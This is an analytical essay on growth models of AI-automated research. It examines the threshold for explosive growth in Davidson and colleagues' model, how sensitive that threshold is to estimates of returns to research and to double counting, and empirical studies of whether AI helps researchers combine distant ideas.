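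AI also can't test every combination, however cheap it becomes. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that just 266 ideas have about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe, and the US patent system has over 150,000 detailed subclasses. Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl, whose model the article describes, argue that any field eventually accumulates too many ideas for even a superintelligent system to search them all efficiently. AI could still help by finding existing knowledge that a researcher would otherwise miss. However, Jones's model already assumes that researchers can sort the combinations without using any resources, so if people are losing that ability as ideas accumulate, AI might be needed just to keep growth steady.

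Automation would change Jones's model more by increasing the number of researchers, which would no longer depend on population growth. Good recipes would be as rare as before. Suppose each 1% of growth in research effort eventually adds 1.5% more ingredients. If the productivity of recipes follows an exponential distribution, productivity also grows by 1.5%, so the returns to research are 1.5. If it follows a normal distribution, the returns are only 0.75. If the number of AI researchers then rises in proportion to productivity, progress speeds up with the exponential distribution and slows down with the normal one, although both have the same enormous supply of untried combinations.

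## Adding automated researchers to a growth model with several fields

In the growth equations so far, people do the research and their number grows at a steady rate. Once AI systems do part of the work, the amount of research also depends on how good AI software and chips are, and on how many chips companies can afford. Davidson and colleagues add these factors to the equation for several fields in a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. Their software and hardware model has four sectors: AI software research, chip research, general research (everything else that makes the economy more productive) and the production of goods and services.

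### How AI labour enters the equation

Suppose AI does a fraction f of a field's research tasks and people do the rest. The field's research effort is then:

R = H^(1−f) × Z^f

H is the number of human researchers and Z is the amount of AI labour. If f = 0.2, ten times as much AI labour raises research effort by about 58%. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, a set of slides on the model, break AI labour down further. It is in effect the product of three things:

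Z = software efficiency × chip quality × spending on chips

In the growth equation, research effort has the exponent λ, so AI labour gets the exponent fλ. Software is part of AI labour, which means that better software now speeds up any field where AI does some of the research. The exponent on software in another field's equation becomes:

φ + fλσ

φ is the knowledge spillover from before. σ (sigma) measures how much AI labour rises when software improves, and it equals 1 here because doubling software efficiency doubles AI labour. The term fλσ is therefore the automation spillover. Chips get the same extra term.

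Suppose materials scientists borrow ideas from software research, with φ = 0.1, and AI does half of their tasks, with λ = 1. The total exponent is 0.6, so a 10% improvement in software makes materials research about 6% faster. Five of those six percentage points come from AI doing research tasks, and one comes from borrowed ideas. Because the equation adds the two effects together, one can't tell which caused an acceleration in the model without looking at the values the modellers chose.

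Davidson and colleagues set φ to zero between all fields in their baseline, so no field gets ideas from another. The only technological feedback between research sectors is through AI labour, because better AI speeds up research in every field. Higher output also pays for more chips. Their general equations allow for knowledge spillovers, but the baseline results don't show whether recombination or other knowledge spillovers would make growth explode.

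### The condition for explosive growth

The condition can be worked out by following a gain once around the loop, as with the two fields earlier. Suppose AI labour permanently rises by 1%, while the number of people stays the same. Four things follow:

- Research effort in software rises by f%, where f is the fraction of software research that AI does. In the long run, software improves by f × r%, where r is the returns to research in software.
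- Chips improve by f × r% in the same way, with their own f and r.
- General research also adds f × r% to the economy's productivity. That raises output by more than f × r%, because some of the extra output pays for machines that raise output again. Workers receive about 60% of income and the owners of machines about 40%, so each 1% of productivity eventually adds 1/0.6, or 1.67%, to output.
- AI labour in production raises output directly. Workers' share of income makes this effect smaller (0.6 × f%), but the extra machines make it larger by a factor of 1/0.6. The two cancel out, which leaves f%.

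All four gains in turn increase AI labour. Better software and chips raise it one for one, and so does higher output, because the model assumes companies always spend the same share of output on chips. If the four gains add up to more than the original 1%, the next round is larger and growth explodes.

Davidson and colleagues use returns to research of about 1 for software, 5 for chips and 0.32 for general research. Dividing 0.32 by 0.6 gives 0.53, so the condition is:

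1 × software + 5 × chips + 0.53 × general research + 1 × production > 1

Each sector's name stands for the fraction of its tasks that AI does. Diminishing returns don't appear separately because each r already includes them.

| Sector | Weight in the sum | Automation needed if AI works only in this sector |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1 | 100% |
| Chip research | 5 | 20% |
| General research | 0.53 | Never enough |
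| Production | 1 | 100% |
| All four equally | 7.53 | 13% |

(The sum has to exceed 1, so each threshold is a lower limit. Automating exactly 100% of software research gives steady exponential growth.)

Automating chip research has the largest effect on the result. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write that automating a task in chip research counts about ten times as much as automating one in production. With the weights above, it counts five times as much as automating a task in production and about nine times as much as automating one in general research, so the column may have swapped the two comparisons.

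Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research in August 2026. If AI did that share of all software research, which is a generous assumption, the sum in the condition would be only 0.26. AI would also have to do about 15% of chip research to bring the sum to 1. AI's share of chip research would therefore be a more useful guide to how close the economy is to the threshold than another figure about AI companies' code.

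### Growth below the threshold

Automation can raise growth a lot without making it explode. If AI does the same fraction f of tasks in every sector and the number of people grows by 1% a year, the equations above give long-run output growth of 1.53% × (1 − f)/(1 − 7.53f):

| Tasks that AI does in every sector | Long-run growth of output per year |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 5.6% |
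| 12% | 14% |
| 13% | 65% |

The first five percentage points of automation add less than one percentage point to growth, and the last one adds about 50 points. According to the column, long-run growth doubles when automation reaches 8%, close to the 7% that this formula gives. An economy could therefore grow 5% or 10% a year, far faster than rich countries have ever sustained, and still be below the threshold. It could also take decades to reach these long-run rates, especially the highest ones.

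The table also shows that forecasts near the threshold are sensitive to small errors. If a forecaster estimates that AI will do 12% of tasks, give or take two percentage points, the result could be anything from 5% annual growth to an explosion.

### What causes the explosion when AI does all software research

In the scenario that Davidson and colleagues simulate, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in the other sectors. The sum is then 1.33:

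| Sector | Calculation | Contribution | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1 × 100% | 1.00 | Within-field speedup |
| Chip research | 5 × 5% | 0.25 | Automation spillover |
| General research | 0.53 × 5% | 0.03 | Automation spillover and economic feedback |
| Production | 1 × 5% | 0.05 | Economic feedback |

Software research speeding itself up accounts for three quarters of the sum. That contribution is exactly 1, and growth explodes only if the sum exceeds 1. The other sectors raise it above 1, and chip research supplies three quarters of what they add. Better AI speeds up chip research a little, and the better chips then run more AI researchers.

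Economic feedback matters much less here. If companies could never afford more chips than they can today, however much output grew, the sum would still be 1.25. If chip research stayed entirely human instead, the sum would be 1.08, and the outcome would depend on whether the returns to software research are 1 or slightly lower.

Automating other research without also automating software and chip research would have much less effect. If AI did all general research and nothing else, the sum would be 0.53. The slides compare this to farming, where tractors produced more food, which supported more people, who built better tractors, yet growth didn't explode. One explanation they give is that research gets harder much faster in most of the economy than in software and chips.

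### Where the figure for chips comes from

The estimate of 5 comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which compared progress with research effort in several industries. For chips, the paper measured progress using Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows by about 35% a year. To measure effort, it added up research spending by 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, then divided the total by the wages of college graduates to get an equivalent number of researchers. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or by about 7% a year. (The published version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), also reports an increase of more than 18-fold.) Dividing 35% by 7% gives returns to research of 5.

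They made the same estimate for the whole economy. Productivity grew by about 1.5% a year while research effort grew by 4% to 5%, which gives returns of roughly 0.3. Returns are much higher for chips because chip research got harder much more slowly than chips improved. Over 43 years, the number of researchers needed to keep up the same pace rose 18-fold, while chips improved about three millionfold.

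The result for chips depends on which research is included. Bloom and colleagues tried several definitions, and the table uses their growth rates of research effort. The other two columns are calculated by division.

| What counts as chip research | Growth of effort per year | Returns to research | Automation needed in chip research alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's research, scaled by the share of its patents that are in semiconductors | 4.8% | 7.3 | 14% |
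| Main estimate | 6.8% | 5.1 | 19% |
| All research at chip firms, and part of it at conglomerates | 7.6% | 4.6 | 22% |
| Intel's semiconductor research only | 13.6% | 2.6 | 39% |

Intel did only 0.4% of the chip industry's research in 1971 and then grew enormously, so its research is a poor measure of the industry's. Without the Intel row, the threshold for chips falls in a fairly narrow range, from 14% to 22%. But all these definitions share an assumption that matters more than the differences between them.

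### Counting the same progress twice

Dividing 35% by 7% attributes all the progress in chips to chip researchers, but some of the ideas must have come from elsewhere. Bloom and colleagues considered this, giving the example of an advance in another branch of materials science that leads to a better chip. They argued that such outside help didn't threaten their conclusion that research productivity was falling, because it would make chip researchers look more productive. The conclusion could still be inaccurate if outside help had been greater in the 1970s than later, but they knew of no evidence for that.

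They were right about their own question, which was whether ideas are getting harder to find. Davidson and colleagues instead use the figure to estimate how much faster chips would improve if AI multiplied the effort of chip researchers, and that estimate depends heavily on who had the ideas.

Suppose half of the progress in chips came from other fields. Chip researchers then produced 17.5% annual growth from 7% more effort each year, so their own returns are 2.5 instead of 5. If AI works only in chip research, it has to do 40% of the tasks to make growth explode, instead of 20%. With equal automation in all four sectors, the threshold rises from 13% to 20%. The scenario with full software automation is less sensitive to this assumption because chips make up a smaller part of its sum, which falls from 1.33 to 1.20.

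These figures leave out any research AI does in the fields that supplied the other half. If AI does the same share of research in those fields, that restores the missing progress. In the next table, research effort in the supplying fields also grew by 7% a year.

| Assumption | AI in chip research only | AI in chip research and its suppliers equally |
|---|---|---|
| All progress credited to chip researchers | 20% | 20% |
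| Half credited to the suppliers | 40% | 20% |
| All credited to chip researchers, with the suppliers' half added on top | 20% | 13% |

The last row counts half of the past progress in chips twice, because it adds a term for outside ideas to a published estimate of 5 that already reflects those ideas. This error alone lowers the threshold by a third. It is an easy mistake to make, because the estimate seems to describe only chip research and the extra term seems to improve the model.

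The threshold also depends on how fast the suppliers' own research effort grew. If it grew by only 3.5% a year, they produced the same 17.5% of growth with half the increase in effort, and the correct threshold with equal automation would be 13%. The original estimate is therefore too optimistic only in some scenarios, such as one in which AI speeds up chip research and leaves materials science, optics and chemistry much as they are.

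### Adding knowledge spillovers from patents

An estimate from the previous sections could replace the invented share of one half. In Liu and Ma's American data, 1% more patenting in all other industries leads to about 0.22% more in the industry that learns from them. If patents track progress, other industries account for about 22% of an average industry's growth. Applying that share to chips leaves growth of 27.3% a year for chip researchers to account for. Their returns fall to 3.9, and the threshold for chip research alone rises to 26%. The narrower margin of error for Liu and Ma's estimate, 0.08% to 0.36%, gives thresholds from 22% to 31%.

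This is a smaller correction than in the invented example, but it still assumes that chips are an average industry. Chip making uses ideas from optics, chemistry and precision engineering, so its outside share may be higher. Citations also miss some of what chip makers learn.

The patent estimate describes percentages of growth, and using it in the growth equation as a spillover elasticity without converting it can give badly wrong results. According to the column, the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. The efficiency of AI software has therefore tripled each year, which is growth of about 110% a year with continuous compounding. If the long-run spillover (s) from AI software to general research were 0.22, AI software alone would have added 24% a year to the productivity of the whole economy, whereas actual productivity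 growth is closer to 1.5%.

The spillover s is the share of growth multiplied by the receiving field's growth rate and divided by the supplying field's. Suppose a tenth of the progress in chips came from ideas in AI software, and a tenth of the progress in AI software came from ideas in chip research. The spillover from software to chips is then 0.1 × 35/110, or 0.03, and the spillover from chips to software is 0.1 × 110/35, or 0.31. The second number is larger only because software has grown faster than chips. The product of the two is 0.01, so a gain that passes from one field to the other and back comes back at 1% of its original size.

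Here is what these spillovers do to the sum when AI does all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere:

| Version of the model | Sum |
|---|---|
| No knowledge spillovers | 1.33 |
| Spillovers added, and each field's own returns cut by a tenth | 1.31 |
| Spillovers added, with returns left unchanged | 1.45 |

Adding the spillovers without double counting changes almost nothing. It moves some of the credit between fields, and the total falls slightly because software researchers benefit from ideas from chip research, and AI does only 5% of that research. Double counting makes the explosion noticeably stronger, and someone could mistake the difference for the effect of recombination.

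Knowledge spillovers could matter much more than this if AI makes fields better at learning from each other, which would raise φ itself. We can't estimate this effect from historical data, because people did all of the past learning. It would be correct to add the increase in φ to the existing estimates, since no past progress depended on it.

### Returns to software research

Software has a smaller weight than chips, but the scenario of full software automation depends heavily on it. Davidson and colleagues chose a value of about 1 for software, a compromise between two figures from the survey by Erdil and colleagues, 0.825 for computer chess and about 1.3 for other software. *GATE* (2025), another model of AI automation, uses 1.25, based on the same survey.

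Neither figure comes from language models. Erdil and colleagues have their best data for chess, but they say even this is weak evidence that research effort drives progress, because they can't correct for the possibility that progress attracted the researchers. In the other fields, the ranges are very wide. The table gives their 90% intervals and the share of software research that AI would have to do at each end of the interval, if AI worked only on software.

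| Field | Returns to research | Automation needed in software research alone |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 | 41%, or never enough |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.46 to 3.67 | 27%, or never enough |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 1.28 to 6.90 | 14% to 78% |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed limits) | 0.25 to 3.10 | 32%, or never enough |

Only one of the four intervals lies entirely above 1. Erdil and colleagues also warn that dividing the growth of progress by the growth of effort probably overestimates the returns in chess by a good deal. The figure of 5 for chips comes from the same method, though they don't test whether it overestimates the returns there too.

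Newer estimates for AI are higher, at about 1.2 to 1.8. With those values, the threshold for software research alone falls to between 56% and 83%, and the sum in the simulated scenario rises to between 1.53 and 2.13. Software could then make growth explode without contributions from any other sector.

Such estimates are weakest in how they measure inputs and progress. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of the research group Epoch AI, illustrates the calculation for leading AI companies. According to a summary of the post, computing power grew at a rate of about 1.3 a year, the number of researchers at 0.85, and algorithms improved at 1.1. (These are continuously compounded rates, so 1.1 means about threefold a year.) With computing power given a weight of about two thirds, effort grew at 1.15 a year, so the returns are 1.1/1.15,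 or 0.96.

The result depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists estimates from 1.5 times a year, for small models, to 10 times a year. Tenfold progress with the same inputs gives returns of 2.0.

Ho and Whitfill also point out that AI workers would replace only the labour in this calculation. If the supply of computing power for experiments stays fixed, two thirds of the research effort doesn't grow, and the effective returns are about a third as large. With a weight of 0.32 on software, automating all software research and 5% of research in other fields would give a sum of 0.65, well below the threshold.

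Double counting can also affect software. Counting only the inputs of a few leading companies leaves out university research, open-source projects and competitors, which have also supplied ideas. If those outsiders continue at their present pace while AI multiplies the researchers inside the companies, the relevant returns are lower than 0.96.

### How the model gets to six years

A sum above 1 means that growth explodes, but it doesn't determine when. In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, with full automation of software research and 5% elsewhere, the model reaches a singularity (infinite output) within six years. No real economy could produce infinite output, so the six years are better read as the time the model takes to leave the range where its equations could hold.

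A simpler calculation shows which assumptions set the date. Treat the whole economy as a single field with automated research, and let the sum of 1.33 be its returns to research. Its growth rate then rises in proportion to the square of the growth rate, and the time until the model reaches infinity is:

1/(β × (r − 1) × starting growth rate)

β is again the speed at which research gets harder. These are the results for several values:

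| r | β | Starting growth rate per year | Years to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | 1 | 110% | 2.8 |
| 1.33 | 0.5 | 110% | 5.5 |
| 1.33 | 0.5 | 55% | 11 |
| 1.33 | 0.32 | 70% | 14 |
| 1.05 | 0.5 | 110% | 36 |

The fourth row uses the values of β and starting growth from *GATE*, which allows for roughly tenfold uncertainty about β. A tenfold change in β changes the date tenfold, even if the returns to research stay the same. A higher β with the same r means a higher λ, so research responds more strongly to extra AI labour. The last row shows why Davidson and colleagues say an economy just above the threshold could take many decades to explode.

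Six years is therefore a possible outcome for an AI industry that starts out growing extremely fast. The simulation is calibrated to recent trends in AI progress, which are exceptional. According to the column, the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. That is more than threefold growth a year, while Moore's law alone would give about 1.4-fold. Most of the difference comes from companies spending more money each year, and they can't keep raising the share of the economy that they spend on chips forever.

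The slides list other simplifications in the model. It assumes that AI does a fixed share of tasks, whatever its abilities, and that nobody moves researchers or money to where they would help most. Real progress could be faster than in the model for both reasons. It could also be slower, because the model leaves out the time it takes to build things and the cost of expanding quickly. These omissions matter most for chips, because the part of the sum that pushes it above 1 depends on factories. Software with a weight of exactly 1 would grow only at a steady rate until the first better chips arrived.

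### When some tasks still need people

The equation for research effort multiplies human and AI labour. In this form, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, more of one input can always make up for a lack of the other. If AI does half of the tasks, a hundredfold increase in AI labour makes research ten times as fast, and each further hundredfold increase makes it ten times as fast again.

Suppose instead that every project needs a month of work by AI and then a month of work by people, and that neither can do the other's part. If AI becomes a hundred times as fast, each project takes 1.01 months instead of two, so research is about twice as fast. No amount of additional AI labour can make it more than twice as fast.

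Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their low thresholds depend on ruling out bottlenecks. With bottlenecks, extra AI labour raises output less and less, so each weight in the condition shrinks as AI labour becomes more plentiful. They call this "endogenous dampening". Other economists think it would be strong enough to prevent an explosion. Davidson and colleagues reply that AI's share of the tasks wouldn't stay fixed, and that the explosion still happens if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

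The example with months shows how quickly automation may have to advance. If AI halves the remaining human work every year, research speed doubles every year, which is very rapid but steady growth. For that growth rate to rise, AI has to take over the remaining work at an increasing pace, or take over all of it. The example is extreme, since people can usually do something useful while they wait, and scarce inputs can sometimes go further. According to the slides, for instance, if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. With milder bottlenecks like these, automation wouldn't need to advance so quickly.

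One can also measure how much AI helps researchers, bottlenecks included, instead of assuming that doubling AI labour always has the same effect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, co-written by Halperin, does this for AI research. Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale of AI models' overall ability, it finds that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point made AI research at least 15% more productive. The authors estimate the actual figure at about 9%, based on reported productivity gains among AI engineers since coding agents appeared, and think it has been rising.

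So the software loop is at about 60% of the strength it needs. If 0.6 replaces the software term in the condition and AI does 5% of the tasks in the other sectors, the sum is 0.93. It falls to 0.80 if returns for chips are 2.5 instead of 5. Both sums are below the threshold of 1, but raising AI's share of chip research from 5% to 7% would bring the first above it.

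## Checking whether AI helps researchers combine distant ideas

Adding past knowledge spillovers to the growth model hardly changed its results. But AI could make future spillovers stronger by helping researchers find and use ideas from fields they know little about, which would raise φ, the spillover elasticity. In the earlier example of optics and chip making, increasing φ from 0.3 to 0.6 would raise each field's growth from 2.86% to 5% a year.

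AI might raise φ by making it easier to combine distant ideas, meaning ideas from fields that people rarely connect. But these combinations would raise φ only if they were useful, and on average they have been less useful than familiar ones.

### Distant combinations before AI

In *Recombinant Uncertainty in Technological Search*, Lee Fleming (2001) measured the usefulness of inventions with US patents by counting how often later patents cited each one. Inventions with unfamiliar components or combinations were less useful on average, but their usefulness varied more, which allowed for breakthroughs as well as failures.

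Whether the extra variation is worth having depends on how many attempts a researcher can afford. Suppose familiar combinations have an average value of 10 with a standard deviation of 3, and unfamiliar ones have an average of 8 with a standard deviation of 6. If the values follow a normal distribution and the researcher keeps only the best result, its expected value is:

| Attempts | Familiar combinations | Unfamiliar combinations |
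|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 13.1 |
| 100 | 17.5 | 23.0 |

A researcher with time for only one project should choose a familiar combination, but one who can run a hundred should try unfamiliar ones. Cheap AI labour could therefore make distant combinations worthwhile even if AI were not especially good at finding them, as long as someone can tell which of the hundred results is best.

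The papers with the most impact tend to draw mainly on conventional combinations of sources and add a few unusual ones. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi et al., 2013) examined 17.9 million papers and checked how often other papers cited the same pairs of journals together. Papers that mixed mostly conventional pairs with a few unusual ones were about twice as likely as the average paper to become highly cited. For example, a paper on heart valves might cite thirty cardiology papers and two on bridge design. Replacing the cardiology papers with more papers on bridges would probably not improve it, so the average distance between a paper's sources is a poor measure of whether AI has helped.

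### AI as ingredient, tool or researcher

AI can contribute to a combination of distant ideas in three ways, which studies often don't distinguish. It can be an ingredient of the invention, like the neural network in a weeding robot. It can be a tool, for example if a seed company uses it to search the literature and predict which crosses will do well, even though the seeds contain no software. Or it could be a researcher, if an AI agent found by itself that a method from optics would help with seeds, and then tested it.

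Patents are best at recording AI as an ingredient in inventions, but that role is the least informative about φ. If every industry put neural networks in its products, ideas from AI would have reached every industry, but seed breeders might have learned no more from optics than before. Automated research would mostly use AI as a researcher, and almost all the statistical evidence comes from years when AI couldn't do research.

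### Evidence for wider combinations

Qu, Eggers and Kumar studied the patents of US firms from 2005 to 2023 in *Unlocking novel knowledge recombinations*. An invention that cited a patent building on AI was more than twice as likely to form a novel combination, according to *The End of “Impossible”*, NYU Stern's summary of the paper. Patents whose most novel citations involved AI were worth 2.94% more on average than similar patents that didn't build on AI.

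Qu and colleagues explain this by describing AI as a "shared layer" between fields. For instance, a farm robot and a delivery van may both use software that predicts how nearby objects will move. An improvement made for the van can then be useful for the robot, although the two machines otherwise have little in common.

Some of the increase could be automatic, because almost anything that uses a new technology is a new combination. The same was once true of electric motors and microprocessors. A comparison with patents that build on another young technology would show how much of the increase is specific to AI.

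Ambitious inventors may also be quicker to use AI and more willing to try unusual combinations. Suppose AI has no effect, and ambitious inventors form novel combinations 20% of the time and other inventors 5% of the time. If ambitious inventors file 80% of the patents that build on AI but only 20% of the rest, the rates of novel combinations are 17% and 8%, so AI would appear to roughly double the rate. Qu and colleagues matched AI patents with otherwise similar patents, which should remove some of this difference, but matching can't remove differences that the data don't record.

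The gain in value, 2.94% per patent, is also far smaller than the gain in novelty. If φ depends on how much useful progress the combinations bring, a doubling of novel combinations shouldn't go into the growth model as a doubling of φ.

*AI and Productivity*, by Acharya, Shao and Xu, provides better evidence on AI's role as a tool. The study uses records of when firms installed AI products to compare firms that had just adopted AI with firms that had not yet adopted it. The data cover 2,600 listed US firms and about 791,000 patents filed from 2011 to 2021. After adopting AI, firms filed more patents, and these received more citations and drew on more distant fields. The effects weren't confined to patents about AI, so the use of AI as an ingredient in inventions can't fully explain them.

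Acharya and colleagues also did more to deal with selection. Innovation increased only after adoption, and adopters spent less on research than other firms on average, so they weren't just the companies that invested most in innovation. When Acharya and colleagues assigned adoption dates to firms at random, the effect disappeared. The results held when they predicted adoption from each firm's links in 2010 to universities that were strong in AI, controlling for its links to the top ten universities.

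The remaining difficulty is that AI adopters also spent more on research, hired more inventors and formed larger teams with a broader mix of skills. If a pump maker installs AI software and also hires five acoustics engineers, its next pump may use ideas from acoustics because of the engineers. The study measures the combined effect of AI and the changes that usually accompany it, which is larger than the effect of the software alone.

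*The Interplay Between AI and Technological Relatedness in Shaping Regional Innovation* (D'Alessandro, Santarelli and Vivarelli, 2026) compared 670 classes of technology in 302 European regions from 1986 to 2021. Regions usually patent most in fields close to those they already know. This tendency was weaker in regions with more AI patents, which also patented more across fields in general. To illustrate with invented numbers, a region with little AI might file ten patents in a familiar field and two in an unfamiliar one, while a region with a lot of AI might file 12 and four. The ratio of familiar to unfamiliar patents would then be three to one instead of five to one.

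Selection could more easily explain this result than the one for US firms. A region with many AI patents probably also has good universities, large companies and investors, which could help it enter new fields. D'Alessandro and colleagues control for many fixed differences between regions and technologies, but a region that became richer or better educated during the period could still produce the same pattern. A region can also enter an unfamiliar field without combining it with a familiar one. If a battery company moves to a region known for ceramics, the region gains battery patents even if the company's work doesn't draw on ceramics.

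*Artificial intelligence and firm technological diversification* similarly found that AI led listed Chinese manufacturers into a wider range of technologies, especially unrelated ones, between 2013 and 2022. The effect on unrelated technologies was weaker in firms that already had a large stock of knowledge.

### Evidence for a narrower range of topics

The main evidence on the other side comes from *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, a 2026 Nature article in which Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. But papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics, and the papers that cited them were 22% less likely to cite one another.

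Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics using embeddings, which place similar papers close together. They drew many samples of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each sample to its farthest paper. This distance is sensitive to outliers because it depends on a single paper per sample, but AI research was also more concentrated on a second measure based on all the papers in a sample.

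The 4.63% figure is the difference in range between samples of papers that use AI and samples of papers that don't. It doesn't show that AI has shrunk the range of science as a whole by that much, because only 0.75% of the papers used AI. It also doesn't measure the range of everything that a group of scientists produces. If 100 ordinary papers cover 80 topics and 100 AI papers cover 76, scientists who write 300 papers with AI instead of 100 without it may well cover more topics in total.

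Selection could affect all of these results. Well-funded laboratories are more likely to use AI and would publish more anyway. Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers and found that those who used AI still published more, but acknowledge that they can't fully establish that AI was the cause.

The main selection problem for the range of topics is that AI works best where data are plentiful. Hao and colleagues found that where scientists used AI was related to the availability of data, but almost unrelated to a topic's earlier impact or funding priority. Scientists may have left topics with little data to use AI. Or scientists already working on data-rich topics may have adopted AI while everyone else carried on as before, in which case science as a whole hasn't narrowed. Following the same scientists before and after they adopted AI would help separate these explanations.

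The lower rate of mutual citation is also ambiguous. Hao and colleagues interpret it as a sign that researchers crowd around popular papers without building on each other's work, but it could also mean that a method has spread widely. They also found that the papers citing an AI paper covered a 3.46% wider range of topics than those citing other papers. A cardiologist and a geologist might both cite the same paper on recognising shapes in images but have little reason to cite each other.

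Other evidence on science is more favourable. *Artificial intelligence in science*, which covers 80 fields from 2000 to 2022, finds that AI increased the novelty and impact of research overall, with little or no gain in some fields and losses in a few.

### How AI can widen and narrow research at once

The patent studies mostly measure the distance between the ideas within one invention, while Hao and colleagues measure the distance between papers. AI can increase the distance between ideas within an invention and also reduce the distance between papers.

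Suppose ten laboratories each study a different material, using only methods from materials science. All ten then start using the same kind of neural network and move to the two materials with the most data. Every laboratory now combines ideas from two distant fields, but together they study two materials instead of ten.

In *The Variance Paradox*, Ghafouri (2025) proposes a mechanism that could cause both changes. AI systems push people's writing towards standard forms, which reduces variety but makes ideas easier to carry between fields. A biologist can more easily use a method from economics if both fields describe their problems as prediction from a table of data. The risk is that the parts of a problem that don't fit the table get left out.

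Acharya and colleagues found a similar combination inside companies. Adopters' patents drew on more distant fields, but a larger share also built on technology the company already had. The pump maker in the earlier example borrows from acoustics to improve its existing pumps.

If many distant combinations repeat the same step, an increase in their number overstates the increase in the growth model's φ. The tenth laboratory to apply a neural network to a material adds much less than the first, which brought in a new idea. The links between fields may also all run through AI, in which case a feedback loop would still depend on how much the other fields contribute to AI.

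### Why faster rivals could discourage ambitious research

Even if AI makes it easier to combine distant ideas, firms might not do so. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) studies this with a model in which each firm chooses how far apart the ideas it combines are. In the model, distant combinations are less likely to succeed but more valuable when they do. A successful firm has a monopoly until a rival replaces its invention with a better one.

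In a simple version without rivals, the chance of success falls exponentially with distance, and the best distance is proportional to how much AI helps. If AI becomes twice as helpful, firms try to combine ideas twice as far apart and succeed exactly as often as before, because they use the whole improvement to attempt harder projects.

Rivals change this because a distant combination gives everyone more to build on, so rivals replace it sooner. Suppose a nearby invention earns $10 million a year and a distant one earns $16 million, with equal chances of success and a discount rate of 5%. Suppose also that rivals replace the distant invention twice as fast. If they replace the nearby one at a rate of 1% a year, the nearby invention is worth $167 million and the distant one $229 million, so the firm chooses the distant one. If AI makes rivals fifty times as fast, the values fall to $18 million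 and $15 million, and the firm chooses the nearby one.

The October 2026 version of the paper simulates what happens as AI does a larger share of research tasks:

| | Main simulation | Alternative values |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI tasks at which distance peaks | About 80% | About 25% |
| Growth of knowledge | Keeps rising | Peaks at about 70% |

Growth can keep rising after distance has started to fall, because firms make smaller discoveries more often. Bazzichi and colleagues also find that, under a fairly mild condition, firms choose shorter distances than would be best for society. A firm considers that its breakthrough will help rivals replace it, but ignores how society benefits from what those rivals discover.

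The version dated 31 March 2026 made a stronger claim, that fully automated research would reduce the distance to zero and undermine the creation of knowledge. That result came from assuming that AI's usefulness depends on the share of tasks people still do, and falls to zero when that share is zero. Bazzichi and colleagues justified this with concerns that AI favours subjects with plenty of data and gives different firms the same suggestions. They dropped the assumption in the October version, where AI's usefulness keeps rising with automation and the return to nearby ideas comes from competition. Citing the paper for the claim that full automation ends novelty therefore means relying on the dropped assumption.

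The model is more useful as a warning than as a forecast. Its simulations use illustrative values, and changing just three of them moved the peak from 80% to 25%. In the main simulation, the distance that would be best for society also has no limit once AI does more than half of the tasks, which suggests that the assumed benefits of opening up new fields are very strong. A single company running AI agents in many fields could use the follow-up discoveries itself, so it would have less reason to avoid distant combinations than the small competing firms in the model.

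Other models predict a different order of events. In *Growth in AI Knowledge* (2025), the economist Joshua Gans treats AI as a way to fill the gaps between things people already know. Bazzichi and colleagues summarize his model as predicting that modest AI encourages incremental research and more capable AI encourages exploration. So we can't tell from theory alone whether automation would lead to more distant research or less.

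### AI as the researcher

In 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why language models hadn't made a single new connection that led to a discovery, although they had read almost everything. Patel suggested that a person who remembered so much would surely notice that a treatment for one condition might also work for another. Sceptics could take the lack of such discoveries as evidence that models can store ideas but not combine them.

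That became much harder to argue in May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its general-purpose models had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry using ideas from algebraic number theory, the study of number systems that extend the ordinary integers. OpenAI hadn't trained the model specifically for mathematics.

In 1946, the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place n points on a plane. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because most points have four nearest neighbours and each pair involves two points.

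Erdős did better by using a longer distance in the same grid. A point has 12 others at a distance of 5, such as the one five steps to the right and the one three steps right and four up. Shrinking the grid fivefold makes these distances 1, which gives about 6n pairs.

The 12 directions come from factorising 5. If each grid point stands for a number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1, then 5 is no longer prime, because (2 + i)(2 − i) = 5. Multiplying two of these factors, with repeats allowed, gives 3 + 4i, 5 or 3 − 4i, all at distance 5 from zero. Quarter turns give the other nine directions. Using more primes gives more directions but makes the distances longer, so the grid has to grow. The number of pairs per point therefore rises extremely slowly, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

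The AI model replaced this number system with an infinite sequence of more complicated ones. In these systems, a fixed set of ordinary primes splits into more and more factors, so the number of choices grows without larger primes. The numbers form a grid in a high-dimensional space, and the proof projects part of that grid onto the plane while keeping the chosen distances equal to 1. The hard part is showing that suitable systems exist without their points spreading out too much, and number theorists had proved the necessary results decades earlier.

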